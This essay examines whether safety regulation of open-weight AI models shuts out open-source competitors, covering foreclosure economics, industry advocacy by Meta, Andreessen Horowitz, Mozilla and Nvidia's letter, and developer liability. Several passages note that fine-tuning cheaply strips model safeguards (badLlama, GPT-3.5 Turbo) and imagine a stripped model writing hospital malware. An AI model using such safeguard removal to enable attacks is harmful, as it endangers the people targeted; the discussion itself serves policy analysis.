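# Do Safety Restrictions on Open-Weight AI Models Shut Out Open-Source Competition?

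## Open-weight models and the meaning of foreclosure

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through an app or programming interface. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the Chinese firm DeepSeek's models are open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's flagship GPT models are closed. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have proposed or passed safety rules that cover both kinds, such as developer liability when somebody misuses a model, testing before release, and duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the browser maker Mozilla and many open-source groups argue that such rules would drive out open-weight developers and leave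 the market to a few closed firms. Others reply that open-weight models warrant stricter treatment, whatever the effect on competition, because nobody can recall a model once it is published.

The first camp fears what economists call foreclosure. Much of the argument depends on how loosely people use the term, and on what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights.

### What a download gives the user

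A language model computes its output from its input using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, and they store what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights, standard software and enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, studied open weights under a 2023 executive order. According to the agency, publishing a model's weights lets users adapt the model in ways the developer didn't plan and run it on whatever machines they choose, and the developer can no longer see or stop what they do.

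The usual way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means further training on new data, such as legal contracts or text in a language that the original training neglected. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and it can also remove safeguards. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, mention "badLlama", a version of Meta's model without its protections, and put the cost of removing such guardrails at under $200. A derivative model is one made by copying, fine-tuning or merging released models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI Act guidelines, the EU treats the person who fine-tunes a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so it doesn't need the other model's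 weights and works even when that model is closed.

A customer of a closed model can get part of this. OpenAI offers fine-tuning through its API, but the customer has to keep the data on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI restricts what the data may contain. The customer also gets whatever version the provider currently serves. *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, published in Entrepreneur, describes how a company that has tested a model on hundreds of its own cases has to test again when the provider updates it. A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to anyone.

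The loss of control matters most for regulation. A closed developer can suspend an account or withdraw a model overnight, but when an open-weight developer takes its files off Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the copies already downloaded keep circulating. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. NTIA notes, however, that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request has more effect.

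### Open-weight is less than open source

Firms and politicians often call all of this "open source", but most of it does not meet the standard of the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the definition of open-source software. Open source means the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, and weights alone come without the code and data that produced them. The Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the training code, the parameters, all training data that the developer may legally share and a detailed description of the remaining data. In a trial of the definition, volunteers passed Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the research institute AI2, but failed Llama 2, Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Grok.

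The Llama 3.2 licence bars companies with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta grants them permission, and it prohibits certain uses. Meta could fix those terms with a few edits. The withheld training data is a larger obstacle to competition because, as Nobel and colleagues argue, an outsider could modify Llama 2 but could not have built Llama 3 from it. Open weights therefore support a lively market in hosting and adaptation, but the next generation of models depends on the few firms that can afford to train them and choose to release their weights.

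The distinction also matters legally. The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from paperwork, but only if the licence grants all four rights of access, use, modification and distribution, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. The European Commission also rules out monetisation. Llama's cap on user numbers is hard to reconcile with these conditions, so a model can be open-weight in practice and still not qualify for the exemption.

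### Why firms give weights away

Training a large model is expensive, and companies that publish their models' weights mostly expect to earn the money back elsewhere. *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？* (李, 2026), a Chinese retelling of an article from the trade magazine InfoWorld, explains how each company benefits. Nvidia sells chips, and cheaper models lead to more use and therefore more demand for chips. Alibaba's Qwen brings customers to its cloud. DeepSeek uses a permissive licence to attract developers and build its reputation. Meta does not want to depend on another company's platform as it depended on Apple's in the smartphone era, and a free model does not threaten its main income, which comes from advertising.

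According to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, Nvidia told the US securities regulator that it would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, which also keep developers on its hardware.

A free model hurts companies that charge for theirs. A company that profits from chips or advertising can accept a price for model access close to the cost of running the model, but a company that sells little besides access cannot. Some publishers give models away but keep a related paid business, much as older open-source companies sold support for free software. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, requires firms that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate separate terms. Research groups such as EleutherAI and AI2 release models so that other researchers can study and repeat the work.

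*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats the decision about how open to make a model as a game. A developer picks a degree of openness ω between 0 and 1, and a second firm then fine-tunes the model for a particular use. The developer earns (εω + δ(1 − ω)) · r, where r is the revenue from the adapted model, δ the share that the developer can charge for and ε a return in reputation. Openness raises the cost of documenting and releasing the model but lowers the cost of hosting it, because users run it themselves. The regulator penalises the developer if ω falls below the threshold for "open source". In the solved game, developers of strong models prefer to stay closed, because their models sell without anyone else's improvements, while developers of weaker models release them partly open. This fits the tendency of challengers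 to publish their models while leaders charge for access. The payoff has no separate term for chips or cloud services, so it describes DeepSeek better than Nvidia. The game also shows that regulation can favour openness, since the penalty falls on closed models.

These motives can change. Meta published Llama, then turned to proprietary models. In August 2026 it returned to open weights with a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release the larger Muse Spark 1.2. The head of the start-up Uniphore said his developers felt almost betrayed by Meta's turn to proprietary models, according to CNBC reporting cited in Assodigitale's *Meta e Nvidia lanciano nuovi modelli di IA open per gli sviluppatori*. A developer can stop publishing for commercial reasons alone, so a shrinking supply of open weights is not by itself evidence that a safety rule is to blame.

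### Three ways a rule can foreclose

Foreclosure means excluding a competitor from a market or raising its costs so much that it no longer constrains its rivals. If a good open-weight model costs little to run, a closed firm cannot charge much more for something similar. That limit on the closed firm's prices disappears if running or releasing the open model becomes expensive enough.

The simplest case is a statute that bans publishing the weights of models above some level of capability, or bans using models from a certain country. A ban on publication shuts out a way of doing business but not necessarily the company, which may still sell access to the same model through an API.

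A statute can have the same effect without mentioning weights if it imposes a duty that an open-weight developer cannot perform. For example, it might require every developer to be able to shut down all copies of a model, or to watch for misuse and cut off the user. A closed developer can do this from its own servers, but an open-weight developer can do it only for the copies it hosts. More money or staff would not help, so Meta would be as unable to comply as a university laboratory.

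The remaining case is a duty that the open developer can perform, but only at a disproportionate cost. Any developer can write technical documentation or commission an audit. If the work costs $2 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it, while a laboratory with $10 million spends 20%. The burden depends mainly on the developer's size, so it is also heavy for a small closed start-up and light for a very large company that releases its weights. The exemptions in the AI Act address this kind of burden. Open-source providers whose models fall below the "systemic risk" level do not have to keep technical documentation, supply it to downstream firms or appoint an EU representative, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

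The cases also call for different remedies. Exempting small firms helps when the cost of complying is disproportionate, but not when a duty is impossible to meet. A legislature can fix an impossible duty only by rewriting it, for instance to cover only copies the developer controls.

### Raising rivals' costs

An incumbent can gain from a rule that excludes nobody if the rule raises its competitors' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains that a firm that raises a competitor's costs profits at once, because the competitor cuts output and the price rises, whereas a firm that sells below cost to ruin a competitor loses money now and hopes to recover it later. Krattenmaker and Salop, in *Exclusion and Antitrust* (1987), give the example of the aluminium producer Alcoa, which allegedly contracted with electric utilities in 1914 to withhold power from rival producers.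 Regulation can also raise competitors' costs, and Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard may cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

In a hypothetical market, one closed firm competes with many small companies that host open-weight models. At a price of p dollars per unit, such as a month's use, buyers want 100 − p thousand units. The hosts supply p thousand, because each additional thousand costs them $1 more per unit. That leaves 100 − 2p thousand for the closed firm. Its own cost is $10 per unit, so its profit is (p − 10)(100 − 2p), which is highest at a price of $30. If a safety rule then adds $20 per unit to the hosts' costs and $4 to the closed firm's, the hosts supply only p − 20 thousand units. The closed firm's profit becomes (p − 14)(120 − 2p), which is highest at a price of $37.

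| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | $30 | $37 |
| Closed firm's sales | 40,000 | 46,000 |
| Closed firm's profit | $800,000 | $1,058,000 |
| Hosts' sales | 30,000 | 17,000 |
| Hosts' profit | $450,000 | $144,500 |

The closed firm pays $184,000 to comply but ends up $258,000 richer. Buyers pay more for less, and the hosts stay in business.

Salop and Scheffman's quick test for such a rule is whether, with the firm's output held constant, the price rises by more than the firm's own average cost. At 40,000 units, the price in this market would rise from $30 to $40, while the firm's average cost would rise by $4. The rule would remain profitable for the closed firm until its own burden reached $10 per unit, half that of its rivals. The gain depends on buyers accepting the higher price, and would disappear if they all stopped buying at the first increase. *Cost-Raising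 Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986), which gives a fuller version, found that price, rivals' output and total welfare can each rise or fall, because a rule may also change how strongly rivals respond to price.

Most safety duties impose fixed costs. An audit, for example, costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, show that an incumbent can gain from a rule that raises fixed costs even when the rule costs it more than it costs its rival. Suppose two equal firms each earn $100 million before fixed costs of $40 million, leaving each with $60 million, and either would earn $225 million before fixed costs if it were alone in the market. A rule that adds $70 million to the rival's fixed costs pushes them above its earnings, so it leaves. Even if the same rule costs the incumbent $100 million, the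 incumbent then keeps $85 million. The argument applies only to costs that a firm can avoid by leaving, such as compliance for its next release, and not to money already spent on training.

With open-weight models, the developer that must follow the safety rules and the hosts that compete on price are often different companies. If the developer stops publishing weights, the hosts keep the old ones but get no new ones, so rules that don't apply to the hosts can still weaken them over time.

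### Effect, intent and justification

People in this debate often treat three questions as one: whether a rule excludes competitors, whether its backers want it to, and whether the exclusion is justified. Answering the first requires looking at costs and substitutes, and comparing what developers do under the rule with what they would have done without it. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so the closed firm in the example above gains whether it lobbied for the rule or opposed it.

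It is hard to infer a company's intent from its policy position alone. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter against early restrictions on open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, meanwhile, lobbied for closer scrutiny, according to a New York Times report cited in *美国AI“开源”转向，背后是一场应对中国崛起的“双轨竞争”* (孙, 2026). Each side's position matches its commercial interest. Hviid and Olczak rightly warn regulators that a firm arguing for a burden on itself may want fewer competitors, but a firm that sincerely thinks open weights are dangerous would argue for the same burden.

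A safety rule can exclude competitors, even when its backers intend it to, and still be justified. In a reply to Krattenmaker and Salop, Liebeler noted that US courts had come to require injury to competition, not just to a competitor. For safety rules, even injury to competition may be worth accepting if the rule prevents enough harm. The raising-rivals'-costs models do not settle that tradeoff. Salop and Scheffman count prices and profits, and put effects outside the market into a separate term, which they expect to be small when a regulation affects only one market. In the debate over open weights, the two sides disagree mostly about the size of that term.

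## The case made by Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla and open-source coalitions

The companies and groups that oppose restrictions on open-weight models make different arguments, but their statements fit together into a single case with four premises:

1. Open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge and how much power they have over their customers.
2. Safety rules burden open-weight developers more than closed ones.
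3. If open-weight developers leave the market, a few closed firms will control it.
4. The rules make people only a little safer, or even less safe.

The advocates conclude that governments should not restrict the publication of weights. Their premises about competition are not enough to support this conclusion, because a rule that excludes competitors can still be justified if it improves safety enough. If a rule makes people slightly safer, policymakers have to weigh that gain against higher prices and fewer suppliers. They can reject a rule that makes people less safe without considering competition. Advocates often claim in the same document both that restrictions make people only slightly safer and that they make people less safe.

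Mozilla mostly argues that openness makes AI safer, while Andreessen Horowitz worries about what compliance would cost small companies. The Open Source Initiative discusses the prices start-ups would pay, and Meta treats concentrated control of AI as the main danger.

### Mozilla and the open-source groups

Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* has 1,821 signatures. Its industry signatories include Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz. Other signatories include the journalist Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the digital ministers of France and Taiwan, and critics of the big technology companies, such as Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute.

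The signers accept that malicious people can abuse open models and ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but they think the same is true of proprietary technology and that wider access and scrutiny make technology safer. They call the belief that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They address competition in one sentence, warning that a rush into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power. They write that history shows this, but give no example.

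The signers also admit that they disagree about how developers should manage and release open models. They deny that proprietary control is the only route to safety, but they don't claim that every model should be open. The text doesn't rule out testing before release or extra duties for the most capable models, and the signers want regulators to have better tools for monitoring large systems. A person could sign it and still support a fairly strict law.

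After the US government began to study open weights, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote a joint letter urging the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether to regulate the publication of open models at all. Mozilla also disputed the argument that such models might carry security risks nobody has thought of yet. Its economic case appears in Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, whose signers expect open-source AI to speed up innovation and competition if governments promote it. They link the benefit to systems that encourage reuse and make it easier for start-ups to enter the market, so it should be larger for a model with a permissive licence than for one with restrictions like Llama's.

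The Open Source Initiative makes the most direct claim about prices in *Openness Made All of This Possible*, published in July 2026 while the Trump administration was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. The Initiative argues that under such limits, start-ups that now build products from cheap models they can modify would have to buy access from a handful of companies, at prices set by the same incumbents that want the restrictions. It says the frontier laboratories would not bear most of the cost. The Initiative accepts that developers should release models more carefully, and it would rather governments labelled and evaluated open models than excluded them.

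The Initiative cites an estimate that companies would have to spend nearly $9 trillion, about 3.5 times as much as they do now, to rebuild the open-source software they use. That software includes decades of operating systems, libraries and other code, much of it written by volunteers, whereas model weights usually come from one company that paid for the training. The estimate shows how much an economy can come to depend on free components, but not what restricting model weights would cost.

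The Initiative also cites research finding no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model for a few hundred dollars, so assessing that claim requires a careful comparison with how easily people get around the safeguards of closed models.

### Andreessen Horowitz and "Little Tech"

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in start-ups and lobbies on their behalf. In July 2024, its founders set out their politics in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), where they call start-ups "Little Tech" and incumbents "Big Tech". They argue that dominant companies, once start-ups themselves, gain political influence and use it to secure laws that block new companies. They call this regulatory capture and blame it for monopolies and cartels in many markets.

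Their manifesto does not mention open-weight models. The firm's policy staff make the link to AI law. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law, while a start-up already short of computing power and talent cannot. He wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate how models are built. He points out that lawmakers did not regulate the protocols beneath the web and email, and that they hold people responsible for attacking someone with a hammer without telling manufacturers how to make hammers.

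That comparison works best for harms such as fraud, where the police can find the offender and a court can order compensation. It works less well when the harm is so large that punishment afterwards does little good, which is why governments regulate how companies make drugs and aircraft. Perault accepts new laws that address risks supported by evidence, provided that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including any harm to competition. He and supporters of stricter rules therefore disagree partly about how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts.

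Perault's objection is about company size, so exempting small companies would address most of it. The exemption would not help a large open-weight developer that is required to control copies of its model held by other people. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, say that SB 1047, the failed California bill, would have imposed such a duty by requiring developers to monitor and control what others do with their models.

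Ramaswamy and Perault also argue that a proposed rule can do damage before it becomes law. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, senators proposed a licensing regime and prominent researchers warned against open releases. The licensing regime did not become law, but developers could see that an open release carried more regulatory risk than a closed one. Ramaswamy and Perault think this probably discouraged American open models and helped Chinese developers take the lead.

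The incentive they describe is plausible, but Meta's behaviour does not fit it well. By their own account, the political mood began to improve in 2024, when NTIA recommended monitoring open weights without restricting them. The White House then endorsed open models in July 2025. Meta was the best-known American publisher of weights throughout the period when the mood was hostile, and it released its first closed model in April 2026, long after the mood had improved. Meta might have released even more without the threat of restrictions, so its decision does not refute the argument, but it does suggest that regulatory uncertainty was not the main thing holding American open models back.

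Ramaswamy and Perault cite research finding that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved users $25 billion. If the figure is right, users were paying more than three times what open models would have cost them, so open models were a valuable alternative. But a gap that large should not have lasted if open models were putting strong pressure on closed developers' prices. Either many buyers don't regard the two as close substitutes, or they had not yet switched.

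### Meta's changing position

Meta, which launched its Llama family of models in February 2023, made the fullest corporate case for open weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that developers need models that they can adapt and that no supplier can take away. He added that giving Llama away did not hurt Meta because selling access to models was not its business. Meta later stopped publishing its best models for a while.

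A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter about AI that surpasses human abilities, he still wanted to share the benefits widely but wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that the company might scale back its releases.

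Muse Spark, which Meta introduced in April 2026, was the company's first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Users could reach it through Meta's app and website, and selected customers through a private preview of its API. Meta cited safety concerns when it declined to release the weights, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) notes that Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would include new open-source models. In July Meta put Muse Spark 1.1 into public preview with what Zuckerberg called "aggressive pricing" compared with OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Meta was now selling access to a model, although Zuckerberg had said two years earlier that this was not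 its business.

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its size as 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer with one graphics card. Meta distilled it from its larger Muse model and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which, unlike Llama's licence, does not cap user numbers. Meta also promised to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

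The same day, Zuckerberg published Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that no single AI system can serve everyone's conflicting values, so safety depends on many people and institutions having powerful AI and checking each other. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they didn't deserve to win, but if everyone had one, courts would work better than they do now. Similarly, he argues that a single owner of a superhuman hacking tool could break into almost anything, but wide distribution would let everyone repair their systems. As a recent example, he points to Hugging Face, which relied on openly available models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident.

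This argument makes market concentration a safety problem as well as an economic one. It is the boldest version of the advocates' case, because it implies that a rule that drove out open-weight developers would cause the kind of danger it was meant to prevent. The argument works only where defenders gain at least as much from wide access as attackers do. Zuckerberg is less sure that this is true in biology. He admits that there are few precedents for judging the risk, and he would rather control the production and distribution of dangerous materials than the spread of knowledge. He writes that the strategy should change if examples of harm emerge.

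Wide access also does not necessarily require open weights. Much of the essay concerns a personal assistant that Meta would offer free to billions of people, and a closed model can reach that many people too. Publishing the weights also gives users independence from the supplier. A reader could accept the examples of the lawyer and the hacker as reasons to give everyone access to strong models without concluding that everyone should have the weights.

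Most of the barriers Zuckerberg wants Washington to lower for American open models are not safety rules. He objects to restrictions on training data, which he thinks disadvantage American developers against foreign ones, and he wants the law to protect distillation. He opposes banning foreign open models but would keep the export controls on chips that slow foreign developers down. His objection to safety regulation is narrower. He opposes a rigid government review before release because he thinks the United States could lose its lead with even a month's delay. He proposes that developers instead give the government unfinished versions of their models during training so that it can prepare.

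Meta also announced that its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for each release and check whether a model meets them. So the company accepts that some models should not be released until someone has judged them safe enough, as it had already shown by withholding Muse Spark. Meta and the supporters of mandatory testing disagree mainly about whether developers may make that judgement themselves.

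### The letter of 24 July 2026

Two weeks before Zuckerberg's essay, Meta joined 24 other organisations in signing Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in the first post from his new X account, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also shared it. The letter appeared a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Moonshot compared to the best American models, and while officials in Washington were discussing a response. Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the signatories did not mention Moonshot or China.

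The signatories begin with the history of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet, and then turn to competition. Open weights let a start-up, university or hospital build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices for every task. An organisation can save the most capable models for hard problems and use small specialised ones for the rest. It also keeps control of its data and avoids dependence on a single supplier. The signatories expect more rivalry among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. Customers who download a model's weights can shop around for somewhere to run them, whereas those who rent a closed model usually have no say over the hardware.

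They concede their opponents' central point on security, that open weights have "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose prohibition because attackers already use advanced AI, and defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and rehearse their responses. They add that people can also steal or misuse closed models, and outsiders may not notice when those models fail. If society relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Outside researchers can examine open models for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.

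The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or push innovation abroad. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, and favour targeted legal and commercial measures over a broad restriction when someone unlawfully extracts value from a closed model. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this the one surprising part of the letter.

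Most of this is an argument against a ban. The signatories do not discuss pre-release tests, reporting duties or liability, which legislators have proposed more often than bans. They also do not explain how to tell when a restriction is no longer premature. They come closest when they ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but this is hard to reconcile with their own account of the risk. If nobody can recall a model after release, a government that waits for a demonstrated harm cannot withdraw the model that caused it. Waiting might still be right if the likely harm is small or restrictions have large downsides, but the signatories never make that comparison.

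Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, which left Anthropic as the only leading laboratory to decline. Anthropic issued a separate statement of its position. Willison counted 235 signatories at the start of August, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives more than 270 by 3 August. The table below lists all 25 of the first signatories and a selection of the later ones, grouped by main business.

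| Main business | First signatories | Some later signatories | What they gain from open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computers | Nvidia, Dell Technologies | AMD, Intel | More people run models, so they sell more hardware |
| Cloud and business software | Microsoft, IBM | Amazon, Google, CoreWeave | Customers rent computing power to run the models |
| AI models | Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs | OpenAI, Cohere | Freedom to publish models when it suits them |
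| Sharing and comparing models | Hugging Face, Arena | GitHub | More models and more users |
| Products that use AI | Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Uber, Spotify, DoorDash | Cheaper inputs and a choice of supplier |
| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | General Catalyst, ARK Invest | Start-ups in their portfolios have lower costs |
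| Associations and non-profits | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla | EleutherAI, Open Compute Project Foundation | Support for their mission or their members |

OpenAI and Google, which earn far more from closed models than from the smaller open ones they publish, signed the letter late. Their signatures are some evidence against the claim that closed incumbents want the law to remove open competitors, but the letter commits them to very little. OpenAI can oppose premature restrictions and still lobby for closer scrutiny of open models, as it reportedly did that summer. Google also has some interest in open models because it rents out computing power to customers who run other companies' models.

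### What the interests prove

Critics often respond to these advocates by pointing to their financial interests. PPC Land reports that Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter, and that Zuckerberg's August essay never mentions advertising. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta can use this income to subsidise its models. According to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*, flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. Even a supporter of open-source AI, quoted by Chan and Ortutay (2026), says that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's models, however open they were.

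Andreessen Horowitz attracts the harshest criticism. A writer for Tech Policy Press argues that the firm wants a hands-off approach to AI because it has invested in AI start-ups, and that the language about Little Tech is "window dressing". The firm's record gives this some support. It joined Microsoft, one of the largest incumbents, in a statement favouring open-source AI, published as Microsoft's *AI for startups* (2024). In their manifesto, Andreessen and Horowitz also condemn policies that block big companies from acquiring start-ups. A venture fund makes money when Big Tech buys its start-ups, but such purchases can concentrate the market that the fund says it wants to keep open.

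The advocates' interest in a claim can make their support for it weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If Nvidia would sign a letter supporting the claim whether or not it was true, Nvidia's signature should leave the reader's estimate at 50%. If another company would sign in 80% of the cases where the claim is true and only 20% of those where it is false, its signature should raise the estimate to 80%. If Nvidia publishes data that others can check, however, the data count as much as anyone else's.

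Some supporters' commercial interests are evidence for part of the case. Replit and Box gain from open weights largely because they would otherwise pay more for models. Companies that sell applications know what they pay for AI and what they would pay without an alternative, so support from these two is a sign that open models do offer cheaper inputs or bargaining power.

A signatory has no such knowledge of the damage a criminal might do with a modified model, and would suffer little of it, since most of the victims would be strangers. The signatories are therefore much more reliable on prices than on safety, but their case against regulation depends on claims about both.

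## Liability for what others do with a released model

Some opponents of restrictions on open weights want developers to owe nothing when others misuse their models. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a16z partner Midha (2024) argued that lawmakers should pursue the people who misuse AI and impose "zero liability at the model layer". American law does not give developers that protection. A court can already order a developer to pay for harm that its carelessness helped cause, so if legislatures pass nothing, judges and juries will decide what developers owe victims.

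### From a release to a lawsuit

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that refuses to write malicious code. A stranger downloads it, removes the refusals with a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning, and uses the modified model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The police never find the stranger, so the patient's family sues the company that trained the model.

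The family would probably claim negligence. It would have to show that the company owed the patient a duty of care, did less than a reasonable developer would have done, and caused the death by that failure. California starts from a broad duty. Section 1714(a) of its Civil Code, cited in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis, makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. Courts narrow the duty partly by asking what the defendant could have foreseen. The company could hardly deny that it could have foreseen somebody stripping the safeguards, because people had already done this to earlier open models. The attack on a hospital is harder to foresee. The family's best evidence would be the company's own tests, if these had found that the model could write working malware without its refusals.

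Avoiding tests may not protect a developer, because a court can treat a failure to look for an obvious danger as careless in itself. American judges often describe reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant should have taken a precaution if it would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If removing malware from the training data costs $1 million and prevents a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, the expected saving is $5 million, so a reasonable developer would pay for it.

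Causation is the company's strongest defence. The family must show that the patient would have lived if the company had kept the weights private or released a safer model. If the stranger could have written the same software with another free model, the release may have made no difference. The company would also point to the stranger's crime. Someone else's deliberate crime often breaks the legal link between a careless act and an injury, but not when the act was careless because it risked that crime. A garage that leaves a customer's car on the street with the key inside cannot escape liability just by blaming the thief. Whether a court would treat published weights the same way depends on how likely such attacks are and how much the model helps attackers.

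The family could also bring a product liability claim. In much of the United States, a commercial seller can owe compensation for some defects even if it was careful. Courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, and weights that anyone can download free are a harder case than an app. The family would often have to show that a safer design was feasible, such as a model that had never learned to write malware and could not easily be fine-tuned to do so. The company would answer that the stranger had altered the product, but that defence is weaker if the alteration was foreseeable.

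a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter from the firm's chief legal officer, notes that strict product liability applies only to a company that sells or distributes a defective product, and not to one that is still developing it. This protects a developer before release. Publishing the weights is a form of distribution, so the point is of little use to an open-weight developer afterwards.

### How the case changes if the model is closed

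A closed developer has more ways to prevent a death caused by someone else's use of its model, because it can suspend that person's account or fix a weakness the day after an attack. A faulty open-weight model stays in circulation, so one mistake can lead to many injuries and lawsuits.

Contracts also help the closed developer. Its terms of service can limit customers' claims against the company and require customers to reimburse it for claims by others. An open licence can disclaim responsibility to the person who downloads the model, but the developer usually doesn't know who that is. Neither contract binds the patient's family, because they didn't agree to it.

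In court, however, control can hurt the closed developer. It processed the stranger's requests on its own computers and may have kept a record of them, so the family can ask why nobody acted. The open-weight developer never saw the requests. The family may also struggle to prove which model the stranger used, especially if several people have modified it and merged it with others. A university that publishes weights for free, and not as part of a business, has a better chance of avoiding product liability than a company that sells access.

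Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards from a closed model, so the difference between open and closed models is smaller than the example suggests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ten training examples that cost less than $0.20. If a customer did this and then used the model to attack a hospital, the altered model would still be running on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI would find it harder than an open-weight developer to argue that the derivative was beyond its control.

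### When a developer will release

A developer that cares only about money will release a model if

B − C − pD > 0

where B is the developer's private benefit, C the cost of complying with the law, p the probability of a harm for which a court makes the developer pay, and D the damages. If the developer can release the model either open or closed, it compares the two results and picks the larger.

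A hypothetical cloud computing company would bring in $60 million in extra cloud sales by publishing a model's weights, or $50 million by selling access to a closed version. Compliance costs $5 million either way. A serious misuse would cause $1 billion in damages, for which the developer is fully liable. The chance of such a misuse is 1% if the model is closed and 6% if it is open, because the developer of a closed model can block most attackers. Other people gain $80 million from the closed model and $200 million from the open one, which they can adapt and run cheaply.

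| $ million | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's private benefit | 60 | 50 |
| Compliance cost | 5 | 5 |
| Expected damages | 60 | 10 |
| **Developer's result** | **−5** | **35** |
| Benefit to others | 200 | 80 |
| **Result for society** | **195** | **115** |

Without liability, the company would earn $55 million by publishing the weights and $45 million by selling access, so it would publish. Liability leads it to keep the model closed instead. Society then loses $80 million in expected value, even after counting the extra harm an open release would probably cause.

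The economic case against full liability is that it will sometimes lead an open-weight developer to withhold a model worth releasing, because the developer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. Liability is usually defended on the grounds that developers will otherwise ignore harm to strangers, but strangers also get most of the benefit of an open-weight model. In the example, the company stops publishing the open model once its chance of misuse rises above 2%, although the closed version is better for society only above 14%. Full liability therefore leads to the wrong choice between 2% and 14%, and the right one above 14%.

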